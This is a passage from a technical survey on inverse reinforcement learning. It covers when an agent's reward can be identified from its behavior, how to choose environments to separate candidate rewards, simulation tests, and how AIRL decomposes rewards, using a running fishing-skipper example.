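| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
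| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No row is a combination of the other two, so the rows determine the three unknown numbers up to a constant. The horizon of seven comes from the general bound 2 × 3 + 1, but the same test shows that five steps are enough.

Without a deadline, the state-only assumption would not identify the reward here, because A is not linked to the other two states. At γ = 0.9, changing the reward by +9 in A, −10 in B and −1 in C has effects that cancel out around both cycles. With a deadline of seven steps, the agent can end partway around a cycle. A path that ends in A gains about 4.8 from this change, and one that ends in B gains nothing. The agent's choices at A affect where it ends, so its behavior rules out this change.

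### When the deadline or the constant reward is an error

The observer has to know what reward the agent gets at the end. Suppose the skipper gets a final reward of −2 for leaving the boat at the reef after the season, but the observer assumes this reward is 0. The observer will find a constant reward that fits her behavior perfectly on every day of the season. This is her true reward shaped with the final reward as its potential. It gives −2.8 for the trip out, 1.2 for a day's fishing and 1 for the trip home. Under this reward, she would sail out on 14% of days in a winter with no deadline, instead of 37%.

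The same thing happens if the observer mistakes the end of the recording for the end of the agent's horizon. If the skipper plans to keep fishing, the future has the same value to her on the last recorded day as on any other, so her policy does not change. An observer who believes she stops that day will conclude that the future never mattered to her. The observer then infers a reward of λ log π(a|s) plus a constant, which again only restates her policy but passes every consistency check. A mouse that cannot tell when the experimenter will take it out of the maze would mislead the observer in the same way.

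The assumption that the reward stays constant is easier to test, since one reward has to explain the policy at every step. If it fails, the observer can weaken it by allowing the reward to change. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward sequence that fits the policy with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, fixes that reward, and repeats the search on the earlier steps. They prove that the algorithm minimizes the number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

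However, the minimum number of changes may not be the true number, and more than one reward may fit the policy within a stretch. In a stretch of one step, for example, the policy shows only how the actions in each state compare. When several rewards fit, the algorithm picks one of them.

### Rewards built from known features

The observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

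r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a)

Here the features f₁ to f_d are known and only the d weights are unknown. This reduces the number of unknowns from one per state-action pair to d, which is often far smaller.

For the skipper, suppose that one feature is 1 on days when she fishes and the other is 1 on days when she makes a crossing, in either direction. In calm weather, Theorem 1 gives a reward of 0.35 − 0.9x for the trip out and −2.50 + x for the trip home. Under the second feature, both trips have the same reward, so x = 1.50. The fuel cost is then 1 and a day's fishing is worth 1, both correct. The constant is also determined, because neither feature applies when she stays in the harbor, so the reward for staying must be zero.

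The result depends on the two crossings having the same penalty. Suppose the trip home really has no penalty because the wind is behind her. The observer will infer a penalty of 0.53 for each crossing and a value of 0.95 for a day's fishing, and will predict that she sails out on 45% of winter days instead of 37%. The observer cannot detect the mistake from the calm-weather record, because it supplies only two independent action frequencies, and some pair of weights fits any two frequencies. If there were more states and actions than features, the observer could use the extra equations to test the assumption.

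Rolland and colleagues prove the general result for two experts (Theorem 7). They add the features as extra columns to the matrix from the rank condition, giving 2|S| + d unknowns. If some combination of the features is constant everywhere, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination is constant and the rank is 2|S| + d, the observer recovers the reward exactly. The same reasoning applies to one expert, with |S| in place of 2|S|, as in the skipper's example.

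Features can even remove the ambiguity caused by an exogenous variable, which no number of experts can do without further assumptions. Rolland and colleagues consider a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, which changes independently of anything the firm does. With 400 states and two environments that differ in how much productivity fluctuates, the original matrix has rank 552, but identification requires a rank of 799.

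They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The larger matrix has rank 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, so the two experts' behavior determines all three weights exactly.

The assumption rules out rewards that depend on productivity alone, but the firm's behavior still contains no information about them. If the firm also received a subsidy that depended only on its productivity, it would invest exactly as before, and the observer would recover the same three weights without noticing the subsidy. Adding a feature for the subsidy would not help, because any weight on it would fit the firm's behavior equally well.

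## Choosing environments that separate the remaining rewards

So far, the observer has had to use whatever environments the expert happened to act in, and some of these were useless. For example, the skipper behaved exactly the same in the environment where a tug occasionally towed her boat home as she did in calm weather. An observer who can choose the environments can look for ones in which the remaining candidate rewards predict different behavior.

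*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this problem for a strictly optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. The expert's behavior shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. The observer must therefore measure the strength of a preference by changing the environment until the expert chooses a different action.

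### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They call the ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational, because no choice of environment can separate them. The remaining ambiguity is experimental, meaning that some environment could separate the rewards but none tried so far has.

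Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent in a gridworld that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. In one of their layouts, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

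For state-only rewards, the representational ambiguity consists of the scale and an added constant, neither of which affects a strictly optimal expert's choices.

To see that nothing else is left, we can rescale each reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. If one candidate then gives a lagoon 0.3 and another gives it 0.5, an observer can separate them by offering the agent a choice between staying in the lagoon and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.4 and to the worst with probability 0.6. If the candidates disagree about which state is best or worst, a direct choice between two states is enough.

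This argument works only if the reward depends on the current state alone. If it could also depend on the next state, no change of dynamics would rule out potential shaping either.

An agent with a constant reward has no preferences, so it may behave in any way, including as though it liked the reef. No algorithm can be guaranteed to recognize such an agent without sometimes misjudging one that does like the reef. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

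### A binary search for the reward

Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can impose any transition dynamics. Their algorithm has two stages.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The observer divides the states into pairs and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay or move to the other state in its pair. If the agent stays in a state, that state is at least as good as its partner. Each environment tests all the pairs at once, so it eliminates half the remaining candidates for best state. With d states, about log₂ d environments leave a single candidate, and the observer finds the worst state in the same way.

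In the second stage, the agent cannot leave the best or worst state once it gets there. In every other state, it can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. On the scale from 0 to 1, staying earns R(s) at each step and the gamble earns p on average, so the agent's choice shows which is larger. The observer then sets the next p to the middle of the remaining range for R(s).

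Suppose fuel is free and the skipper cares only about where her boat is. The harbor is the worst place and the reef is the best, and the lagoon is worth 0.3 on this scale, which the observer doesn't know. From the lagoon, a tug offers to take her to the reef with probability p and otherwise to the harbor, in either case for good:

| Chance of the reef | Her choice | Remaining range for the lagoon |
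|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes the tow | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Takes the tow | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Takes the tow | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Each environment rules out half of the remaining range. If the observer had started with an environment where the chance of the reef was 90%, the agent would also have taken the tow, but that choice would have ruled out only the top tenth of the range.

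The observer can run this search for every state in the same environment, using a different p for each state. Finding all the rewards to within ε then takes about log₂(1/ε) environments, and both stages together take O(log(d/ε)). With 1,000 states and ε = 0.001, that is about 30 environments. An entropy-regularized expert would make the search unnecessary, because how often the expert chooses each action already shows how much better one action is than another.

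### Observers with a limited choice of environments

Few observers can offer such gambles. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to another with probability 0.375. Amin and Singh call arbitrary control of the dynamics unrealistic, and they also study an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments. This observer may see the expert's whole policy in each environment or only a path through some of the states.

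Their algorithm for this observer is greedy. It starts with the set of all rewards within some bounds and measures the set by its volume. For each available environment, it lists the behaviors that the remaining rewards would produce and computes how much volume each behavior would rule out. It then picks the environment that rules out the most volume in the worst case. The observer watches the expert there and discards the rewards that don't fit, and the process repeats.

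This shortsighted rule works fairly well because the environments have diminishing returns. An environment may rule out fewer additional rewards if the observer uses it later, because earlier environments have already ruled out some of the same ones. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy algorithm achieves the same reduction, to within a volume of ε, with at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume.

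The logarithm can still be large when there are many states. With 100 states, shrinking the range for each state's reward by just under 5% reduces the volume to 1% of its initial value, and halving every range divides the volume by 2¹⁰⁰. For an ε that small, the greedy algorithm could need up to about 70 times as many environments as the best strategy, according to the bound.

In simulations, it needed far fewer. Amin and Singh used mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 in the rest. The observer could build walls and saw the agent's full policy in each maze. The error is the largest difference between the inferred and true rewards over all squares, averaged over 20 simulations:

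| Method | Mazes observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Best method with random mazes | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so an observer with that error could easily miss one. By the end, the error had stopped falling with random mazes but was still falling with the greedy method, even though that method compared only 10 randomly drawn mazes in each round. The test was favorable in one respect, because every method picked its final answer with a rule that prefers rewards with few nonzero values, and the true rewards had only six.

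Placing walls measures rewards less precisely than offering gambles. Suppose the agent is on a square worth 1 and can walk down an empty corridor to the square worth 10. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.8, it leaves if the corridor takes 11 steps and stays if it takes 13. From these two choices, the observer learns that the first square is worth between 0.69 and 1.07. A corridor of 12 steps would narrow this range, but it is impossible here because all routes between the same two squares on a grid differ in length by an even number of steps. To narrow the range further, the observer needs other comparisons, such as whether the agent will detour through the first square.

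### Learning from corrections

In the work so far, the observer only watches, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's total reward in each task is the sum of a known task reward and an unknown personal reward that stays the same across tasks. For a self-parking car, the task reward might be for getting into the space, and the personal reward for courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing them in. The learner proposes a policy for each task. A policy that falls short of the person's optimum by more than ε counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates what to do.

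If the learner can choose the tasks, it can skip the proposals and ask for demonstrations. Amin and colleagues set the personal reward of one reference state to 0 and assume that the others lie between −1 and 1. In their environment, the person can stay in a state or move to the reference state and remain there. The learner changes only the task reward, and the dynamics stay fixed. If the task reward for being in the lagoon is −0.5 and the person stays there anyway, the lagoon's personal reward must be at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so the learner finds all the personal rewards to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many states there are.

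The known task rewards also determine the scale, because a person who liked the lagoon twice as much would put up with twice the penalty. Only the added constant remains unknown.

If an adversary chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward, because the adversary can repeat one task forever and the learner can copy the person after the first demonstration without learning anything more. Amin and colleagues therefore limit the number of mistakes the learner makes, rather than requiring it to identify the reward. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its center. A mistake shows that the person's policy earns more than the learner's under the true reward. The learner then discards the half of the ellipsoid where this is false and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

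This learner makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, where d is now the number of states other than the reference state. With 10 states and ε = 0.1, the explicit bound in the proof is about 860 mistakes. If the learner chooses the tasks, four demonstrations are enough to find each state's reward to within 0.1.

Part of this gap is unavoidable. An adversary can ask about one state at a time and set the task reward so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong. Amin and colleagues show that this strategy can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). They prove this in a slightly more general setting, then carry the result over to environments of this kind. A learner that chooses its own tasks avoids the factor d by asking about all the states in one demonstration.

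The method also extends to a person who shows single paths instead of whole policies. The person has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach it. The learner waits for a batch of corrections before it updates, which multiplies the bound on mistakes by roughly 1/ε².

### Choosing by regret or by information

The greedy method of Amin and Singh is designed to remove as many candidates as possible, including ones that differ only in places no good policy would visit. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for environments where the remaining uncertainty would cause large losses. Their observer draws many rewards from its current beliefs and, for each available environment, finds the policy with the smallest average loss over these rewards.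 It then asks the expert to act in the environment where this smallest average loss is largest. If that loss is zero in every available environment, the average of the candidate rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them, even if the observer hasn't identified the reward.

A test of this method used a maze with three goal squares, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1 per square. The observer could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, the method had located all three goals and all the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the expert only went to the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all three goals.

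For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, with one state-only reward for all environments and a separate shaping term for each. The tasks were a continuous maze and three simulated robots, with altered walls, gravity or body features. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows the return in 10 unseen versions of each task, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

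| Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| The original environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| The original environment only, behavioral cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Most of the benefit on the robots seems to come from having several environments. Choosing them by regret helped in the maze and on Swimmer, but these gains are only about 1.2 to 1.5 times their standard errors, and random choice did slightly better on the other two tasks. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions worked better than using any of the inferred rewards, so the changes in that task evidently did not require different behavior.

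Villin and colleagues provide the guarantees that this approach lacked. Their observer first goes through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose optimal policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the bound on the worst loss across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on how many independent parts of the reward can be learned from the environments, but not on the number of environments. If most environments are redundant, an observer who keeps cycling through all of them wastes most of the demonstrations.

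In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the list did after 100. In another test, they used 10 randomly generated environments with 20 states each. When all 10 revealed the same information, choosing among them made no difference. When some were much more distinctive than others, 100 demonstrations led to these worst-case losses over 1,000 unseen environments:

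| How the observer chose | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| By information, without the first phase | 0.126 |
| By information, after the first phase | 0.136 |
| By the regret method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.244 |

The first phase is included for the proof, and the algorithm did slightly better in tests without it. All these tests used small environments where the observer could compute everything exactly.

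The two methods differ in how often they choose mazes in which the expert cannot reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such mazes a waste of a demonstration, and one reason they give for choosing by regret is that it generally avoids them. The method of Villin and colleagues often chooses them. An entropy-regularized expert with no goal in reach takes every action equally often, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A strictly optimal expert could do anything there, so its behavior would show nothing about the reward.

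Sometimes the person giving the demonstrations can choose the environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a teacher who already knows the reward lists every constraint on it that the training environments could reveal. The teacher then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining constraints, and picks demonstrations or other feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. In tests on two kinds of gridworld, the resulting rewards led to no loss or almost none in 10 unseen layouts. The teacher needed about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and the type of feedback. Feedback drawn at random came from slightly more environments but led to larger losses. An observer who doesn't know the reward cannot use this method directly, because predicting the feedback requires knowing the reward.

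### When the observer cannot change the dynamics

Some observers have only one environment but can choose which parts of it to explore. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who starts without knowing the transition dynamics. The observer moves through the environment, sees where actions lead, and learns what the expert would do in each state it visits. Their algorithm plans routes toward states where more data would most reduce the error of plausible policies.

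In an environment with four paths, one of which leads to a reward, the algorithm needed about 10,800 samples to bring the loss below a set threshold, while random exploration needed 17,800. An observer who could sample any state without traveling there needed about 1,900. In three smaller environments, the algorithm did about as well as random exploration.

This method finds the feasible reward set faster but does not make it smaller. If the observer explored the skipper's calm waters this way, the whole line of candidate rewards from Theorem 1 would remain.

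Amin and colleagues show that an observer who cannot change the environment can still learn more about the agent's reward by changing the task rewards. A psychologist who cannot rebuild a maze, for instance, could put known amounts of food in different places. After O(d² log(d/ε)) well-chosen tasks, the error in the inferred reward is proportional to ε divided by a measure of how much the available policies differ in the states they visit. If every policy visits some group of states equally often, this measure is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. For example, no payment would show how much the skipper dislikes storms, because she meets the same weather whatever she does.

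## Simulations that compare the inferred reward with the true one

In a simulation, researchers can check an inferred reward directly because they chose the true one. They pick a reward and an environment, compute the policy of an agent that maximizes the reward, and give the inference method only the policy or a record of behavior. They then subtract the true reward from the inferred one, and the difference should be the same for every state and action.

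The simulated experts in this section are all entropy-regularized, as the inference methods assume. Most of the methods are also given the exact policy, dynamics and discount factor. Success therefore shows that the algebra and code work when the assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that people or trained machines satisfy them.

### One discount factor, then two

Cao and colleagues generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, drew a random reward, and computed the expert's policy for γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They then searched for a reward and a value function that would reproduce this policy. They started from a random guess and took 2,000 small steps, each reducing the squared error in the action probabilities. They repeated the search from six different guesses.

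The search matched the policy's action probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but the inferred rewards were wrong. By Theorem 1, many rewards fit this policy, so the reward a run finds depends on where it starts.

Cao and colleagues then added the policy of a second expert with the same reward and environment but with γ = 0.25. The search consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. They attribute the remaining error to the search algorithm.

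The fit to the policies was worse this time, with errors on the order of 0.001. A close fit to behavior was therefore a poor indicator of whether the inferred reward was correct.

The choice of two very different discount factors made the test easier. Suppose the observer has seen the skipper in calm weather at γ = 0.9 and is considering the false reward with free trips out. The second record has to expose it:

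| Second discount factor | Days she sails from the harbor, true reward | Same, free trips out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 52% |
| 0.89 | 58.1% | 58.6% |

At γ = 0.25, a few months of records would be enough to reject the false reward, but at γ = 0.89 an observer who has to count days would need tens of thousands of them. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on whether the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies cause only small errors in the solution. They measure this using the system's singular values, which show how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. Their measure is the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constant that no behavior reveals.

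### Random dynamics and a grid

Rolland and colleagues computed the rank of the experts' matrix before recovering the reward, so their experiments test the identification condition as well as the recovered reward. They also solved the equations by least squares instead of searching step by step.

The first simulations used random dynamics and a random reward, with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1, in all 100 draws. This is expected, because when every transition probability is random, the rank can fall short only through an exact coincidence, which has probability zero. Environments with more structure are a harder test, because rules such as "the agent can only move to a neighboring square" can produce these coincidences systematically.

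Their second environment was a 10-by-10 grid with four actions: up, down, left and right. The agent moved as intended with probability 1 − α and to a random neighboring square with probability α. If it walked into the edge, it stayed where it was. The reward combined a value for each square with a penalty for each direction: 30 for right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up.

With α = 0.4 for one expert, α = 0.2 for the other and γ = 0.9 for both, the environments passed the rank test, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant. It also succeeded when α stayed fixed and only the discount factor changed. In a further test, the true reward depended only on the square, and the method recovered it without being given the information that the action was irrelevant.

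Changing the noise works for much the same reason as changing the discount factor. The random moves do not depend on the action, so a higher α gives the agent less influence over its future. Putting these dynamics into the equation for w₁ and w₂ shows that any two different noise levels would identify the reward in this grid.

However, the result depends on what happens at the edges of the grid. If an agent leaving one side reappeared on the opposite side, and the squares were colored like a chessboard, every move would take it to a square of the other color. An extra reward for black squares would then never affect its behavior, at any noise level or discount factor. In the grid that Rolland and colleagues used, the agent can walk into the edge and stay on the same color, so its behavior reveals whether it prefers black squares.

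### Wind and investment

Rolland and colleagues next added wind to the grid. The wind blows in one of four directions, chosen independently at each step, and pushes the agent one square in addition to its own move. Including the wind direction in the state gives 400 states. Because the wind is exogenous, no number of experts can identify the reward.

The experts faced different wind distributions. Each of the first four narrowed the set of possible rewards, but further experts did not narrow it any more. With four experts, the inferred reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it in an unseen wind distribution had the same policy as one trained on the true reward.

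Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. The case of two directions suggests why. Suppose the wind blows east 30% of the time for one expert and 60% for another, and the observer wants to predict behavior when it blows east 90% of the time. Since 0.9 = 2 × 0.6 − 0.3, any average under the 90% wind is twice the average under the 60% wind minus the average under the 30% wind.

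A false reward that fits both experts distorts their value functions in the same way, up to a constant, because the agent has enough influence over its position. The distortion cancels when actions are compared under either observed wind, so it also cancels under the new one. With four wind directions, the observer generally needs four distributions to build every other one from them.

Two experts with the same wind distribution but different discount factors were enough for the observer to predict behavior under a third discount factor. The moves on this grid do not quite commute because of the edges, so this is another case where such predictions succeed without the commuting condition.

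The investment model also had 400 states, which combined 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and it had 20 possible rates of investment. The two experts differed only in the standard deviation of their productivity shocks, which was 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other. The rank of 552 is 247 short of the 799 needed for identification, and the exogenous productivity accounts for only 19 of the missing dimensions. The other 228 remain because the two environments are so similar, and less similar environments might remove some of them.

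The pair nevertheless passed the test for predicting a third environment, where the standard deviation was 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the observed values. An agent trained there on the inferred reward matched one trained on the true reward. When the method was also given the three features, it recovered the true weights of 1 for output, 1 for remaining capital and −1 for investment.

| Environment | Difference between experts | Reward identified | Predictions tested |
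|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 18 states | Dynamics | Yes | None needed |
| Grid, 100 states | Noise or discount factor | Yes | None needed |
| Windy grid, 400 states | Wind, four experts | No | Correct under a new wind distribution |
| Windy grid, 400 states | Discount factor, two experts | No | Correct under a third discount factor |
| Investment, 400 states | Size of productivity shocks | Only with known features | Correct under larger shocks |

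The correct predictions all concern changes that leave the exogenous variable exogenous. Rolland and colleagues did not test an environment like the skipper's sheltered reef, where the agent can influence such a variable and the unknown part of the reward matters. They report the ranks for fewer than four wind experts, but not how far the resulting policies were from the right ones. The experiments therefore confirm that predictions succeed when the rank test is passed, but they do not show how much worse the policies are when a failed test is ignored.

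### Rewards that change over time

An observer can use assumptions about how the reward varies instead of changing the environment. Shehab and colleagues keep the dynamics and discount factor fixed during learning and let one agent's reward change over time. They test in experiments whether an observer can recover the true reward under two such assumptions: that the reward changes rarely, and that it combines a small number of unknown features.

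The agent moves for 50 steps on a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a home in one corner and water at the bottom. It might explore at first, then become thirsty and look for the water, and finally go home. For the first test, Shehab and colleagues drew random rewards that switched at five random times and ran their algorithm, which finds the reward sequence with the fewest switches. They scored the inferred switching times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. These are averages over 10 reward sequences:

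| Recorded trajectories | Score | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 800,000 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

Eight million trajectories of 50 steps contain 400 million actions, which is a lot of data for an agent with 25 states. But the policy can differ at every step, so there are 5,000 independent probabilities to estimate. When data are scarce, the algorithm allows a wide margin of error around each estimate and finds a simpler reward that fits within the margins, so it misses switches but does not produce false ones.

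This test scores only when the reward changed, not whether the inferred rewards between the switches are right.

In the second test, the true reward at each step was a weighted sum of two features, being at home and being at the water, and the weights drifted randomly. The method was not given the features or their number. With two features, the matrix whose columns are the rewards at the 50 steps has a rank of 2. Shehab and colleagues therefore looked for a low-rank matrix among those that fit the policy. Minimizing the rank is hard, so they minimized the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

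Shehab and colleagues had to align the inferred features with the true ones before the two matched closely. Comparing them requires some alignment because many pairs of features can generate the same rewards. The match shows that the method found the right combinations of features, but an observer without the true features could not tell which combinations the agent was using.

They also tested these rewards under new dynamics. In one new grid, barriers blocked some moves, and in the other, "sticky" squares held the agent in place 80% of the time. For each inferred reward, they computed the best policy in the new grid and the log-likelihood it gave to sample behavior from an agent with the true reward. The table shows how far each policy fell short of the true one, so smaller is better:

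| Policy | With barriers | With sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| From the low-rank reward | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| From an earlier method for drifting rewards | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| From a reward that stays constant over time | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| The old policy, unchanged | 0.036 | 0.080 |

The low-rank reward did best in both grids. In the grid with barriers, the old policy beat both competing rewards, so using a wrong reward there was worse than assuming that the agent would not change its behavior. The low-rank method had an advantage because the true reward had exactly the structure it assumes. The method for drifting rewards also had an advantage, since it assumes the kind of random drift that generated the weights.

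### Many agents in one environment

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward from agent to agent. All the agents act in the same environment, and the observer then uses the inferred rewards to predict behavior under different dynamics. One example is predicting how commuters with different preferences about speed, cost and crowding will reroute if a city closes a train line.

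Adding agents of this kind does not reduce the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because each new agent has its own reward and its own n free numbers. Tran and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a normalization like the one Hao and colleagues use, and assume that every agent's true reward satisfies it. If that assumption is false, data from more commuters will not correct the resulting error.

The additional agents also make up for the fact that each one visits only a few states. The method builds a table with one row per agent, recording the log-odds of each action relative to a reference action in each state. It assumes that every row is a weighted sum of the same k patterns. Suppose skippers differ only in how much they like fishing and how much they like calm water, which gives two patterns. If one skipper never visits the lagoon, an observer could estimate her two weights from her choices elsewhere,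 then use other skippers' choices in the lagoon to fill in hers. This works only if the skippers who do visit the lagoon differ enough to reveal both patterns there.

Tran and colleagues report tests in three domains, including RecSim, a simulator of recommendation systems. Their method recovered rewards more accurately than the alternatives in states an agent had not visited, and its policies lost less reward in new environments. It was also faster, because it does the slow part of the calculation once for each pattern instead of once for each agent. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power 0.21, so doubling the number of agents added about 16%. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times as fast as one that treats each agent separately.

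Some of this speed comes from using log-odds in the implementation, where the exact formula for the reward uses the logarithms of the action probabilities. The log-odds leave out a term that differs from state to state, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting error may not vanish when actions affect the next state. In their comparison, it had little or no effect on the accuracy of the rewards.

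The error can be large in other environments. If the skipper's reward for staying is set to zero, the exact formula gives the earlier rewards of 8 for sailing out and −11 for sailing home. The shortcut gives 0.35 and −3.35, which are her log-odds. An agent with the shortcut's rewards would sail from the harbor on about a quarter of calm days, while the skipper does so on 59%. An observer could catch this mistake without knowing the true reward by checking whether the inferred reward reproduces the behavior in the original environment.

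## Tests that retrain an agent on the inferred reward

In a small grid, researchers can subtract the true reward from the inferred one and compute the best policy for either. This is much harder for a simulated robot, whose state is a long list of positions and speeds. Nobody can compute its best policy exactly, and two rewards may differ greatly in states that never matter. Researchers therefore test a reward inferred from an expert in one environment by changing the dynamics, training a new agent on the inferred reward alone, and scoring that agent by the true reward.

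The score is hard to interpret without two comparisons. An agent trained on the true reward in the new environment shows how much the training algorithm can achieve there. The expert's old policy, used unchanged, shows whether the new environment requires different behavior. In winter, for example, an agent trained on an inferred reward that omits the skipper's fuel cost earns −0.53 in true reward starting from the harbor, while an agent trained on the true reward stays there and earns 0. The expert's old policy, which is optimal in calm weather, also earns −0.53, so retraining on the inferred reward did no better than reusing that policy.

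Passing a transfer test is only limited evidence that the inferred reward is disentangled. A disentangled reward must give the right policy under every transition dynamics in a stated set, and the test tries only one or a few of them.

### How AIRL infers a reward

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to produce rewards that pass this test. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the expert and, at the same time, a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a recorded step came from the expert:

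D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the imitating policy, and f is a function that AIRL learns. In each round, the policy acts in the environment, and AIRL adjusts f to make D high for the expert's steps and low for the policy's. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximizes f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1. The next round starts with the improved policy.

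Once the policy matches the expert's, the classifier cannot distinguish the two, so D is 1/2 everywhere. The formula then gives f = log π(a|s), where π is now the expert's policy. This reward only restates the policy, so it is enough for imitation but not for predicting behavior under new dynamics.

To get a more useful reward, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

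The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. The new agent receives g as its reward, and h is meant to absorb the part of f that comes from planning ahead. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and decomposability holds.

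We can check this with the skipper whose fuel is free and who earns 1 for each day that begins at the reef. In calm weather with γ = 0.9, she chooses the action that leads to the reef on 71% of days. The logarithms of her action probabilities are −0.34 and −1.24, so AIRL has to satisfy four equations:

| Move | What f must equal |
|---|---|
| Harbor to reef | g(harbor) + 0.9h(reef) − h(harbor) = −0.34 |
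| Harbor to harbor | g(harbor) + 0.9h(harbor) − h(harbor) = −1.24 |
| Reef to reef | g(reef) + 0.9h(reef) − h(reef) = −0.34 |
| Reef to harbor | g(reef) + 0.9h(harbor) − h(reef) = −1.24 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that h is 1 higher at the reef. Comparing the first with the third then shows that g is also 1 higher at the reef, which is correct.

The split helps only if g cannot depend on the action. If it can, h = 0 and g(s,a) = log π(a|s) satisfy all four equations, as does any other h with a matching g. The values of h are the free numbers of Theorem 1, one for each state. When the current carries a drifting boat across, the state-only g correctly predicts that this skipper runs her engine on 29% of harbor days. The solution with h = 0 predicts 71%, because it rewards her for repeating her old actions.

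Discarding h after training is optional in theory, since shaping on the next state is harmless as long as γ stays the same.

### Random transitions

The proof needs its assumption of deterministic dynamics. In winter, the skipper's attempts to leave the harbor sometimes fail. The value of f depends on whether an attempt succeeds, but log π(sail|harbor) is a single number. The two can match only if h is the same at the reef and in the harbor, and then f cannot account for her preference between actions. AIRL therefore has no exact solution here, even though her reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues describe f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of how much better the action is than average.

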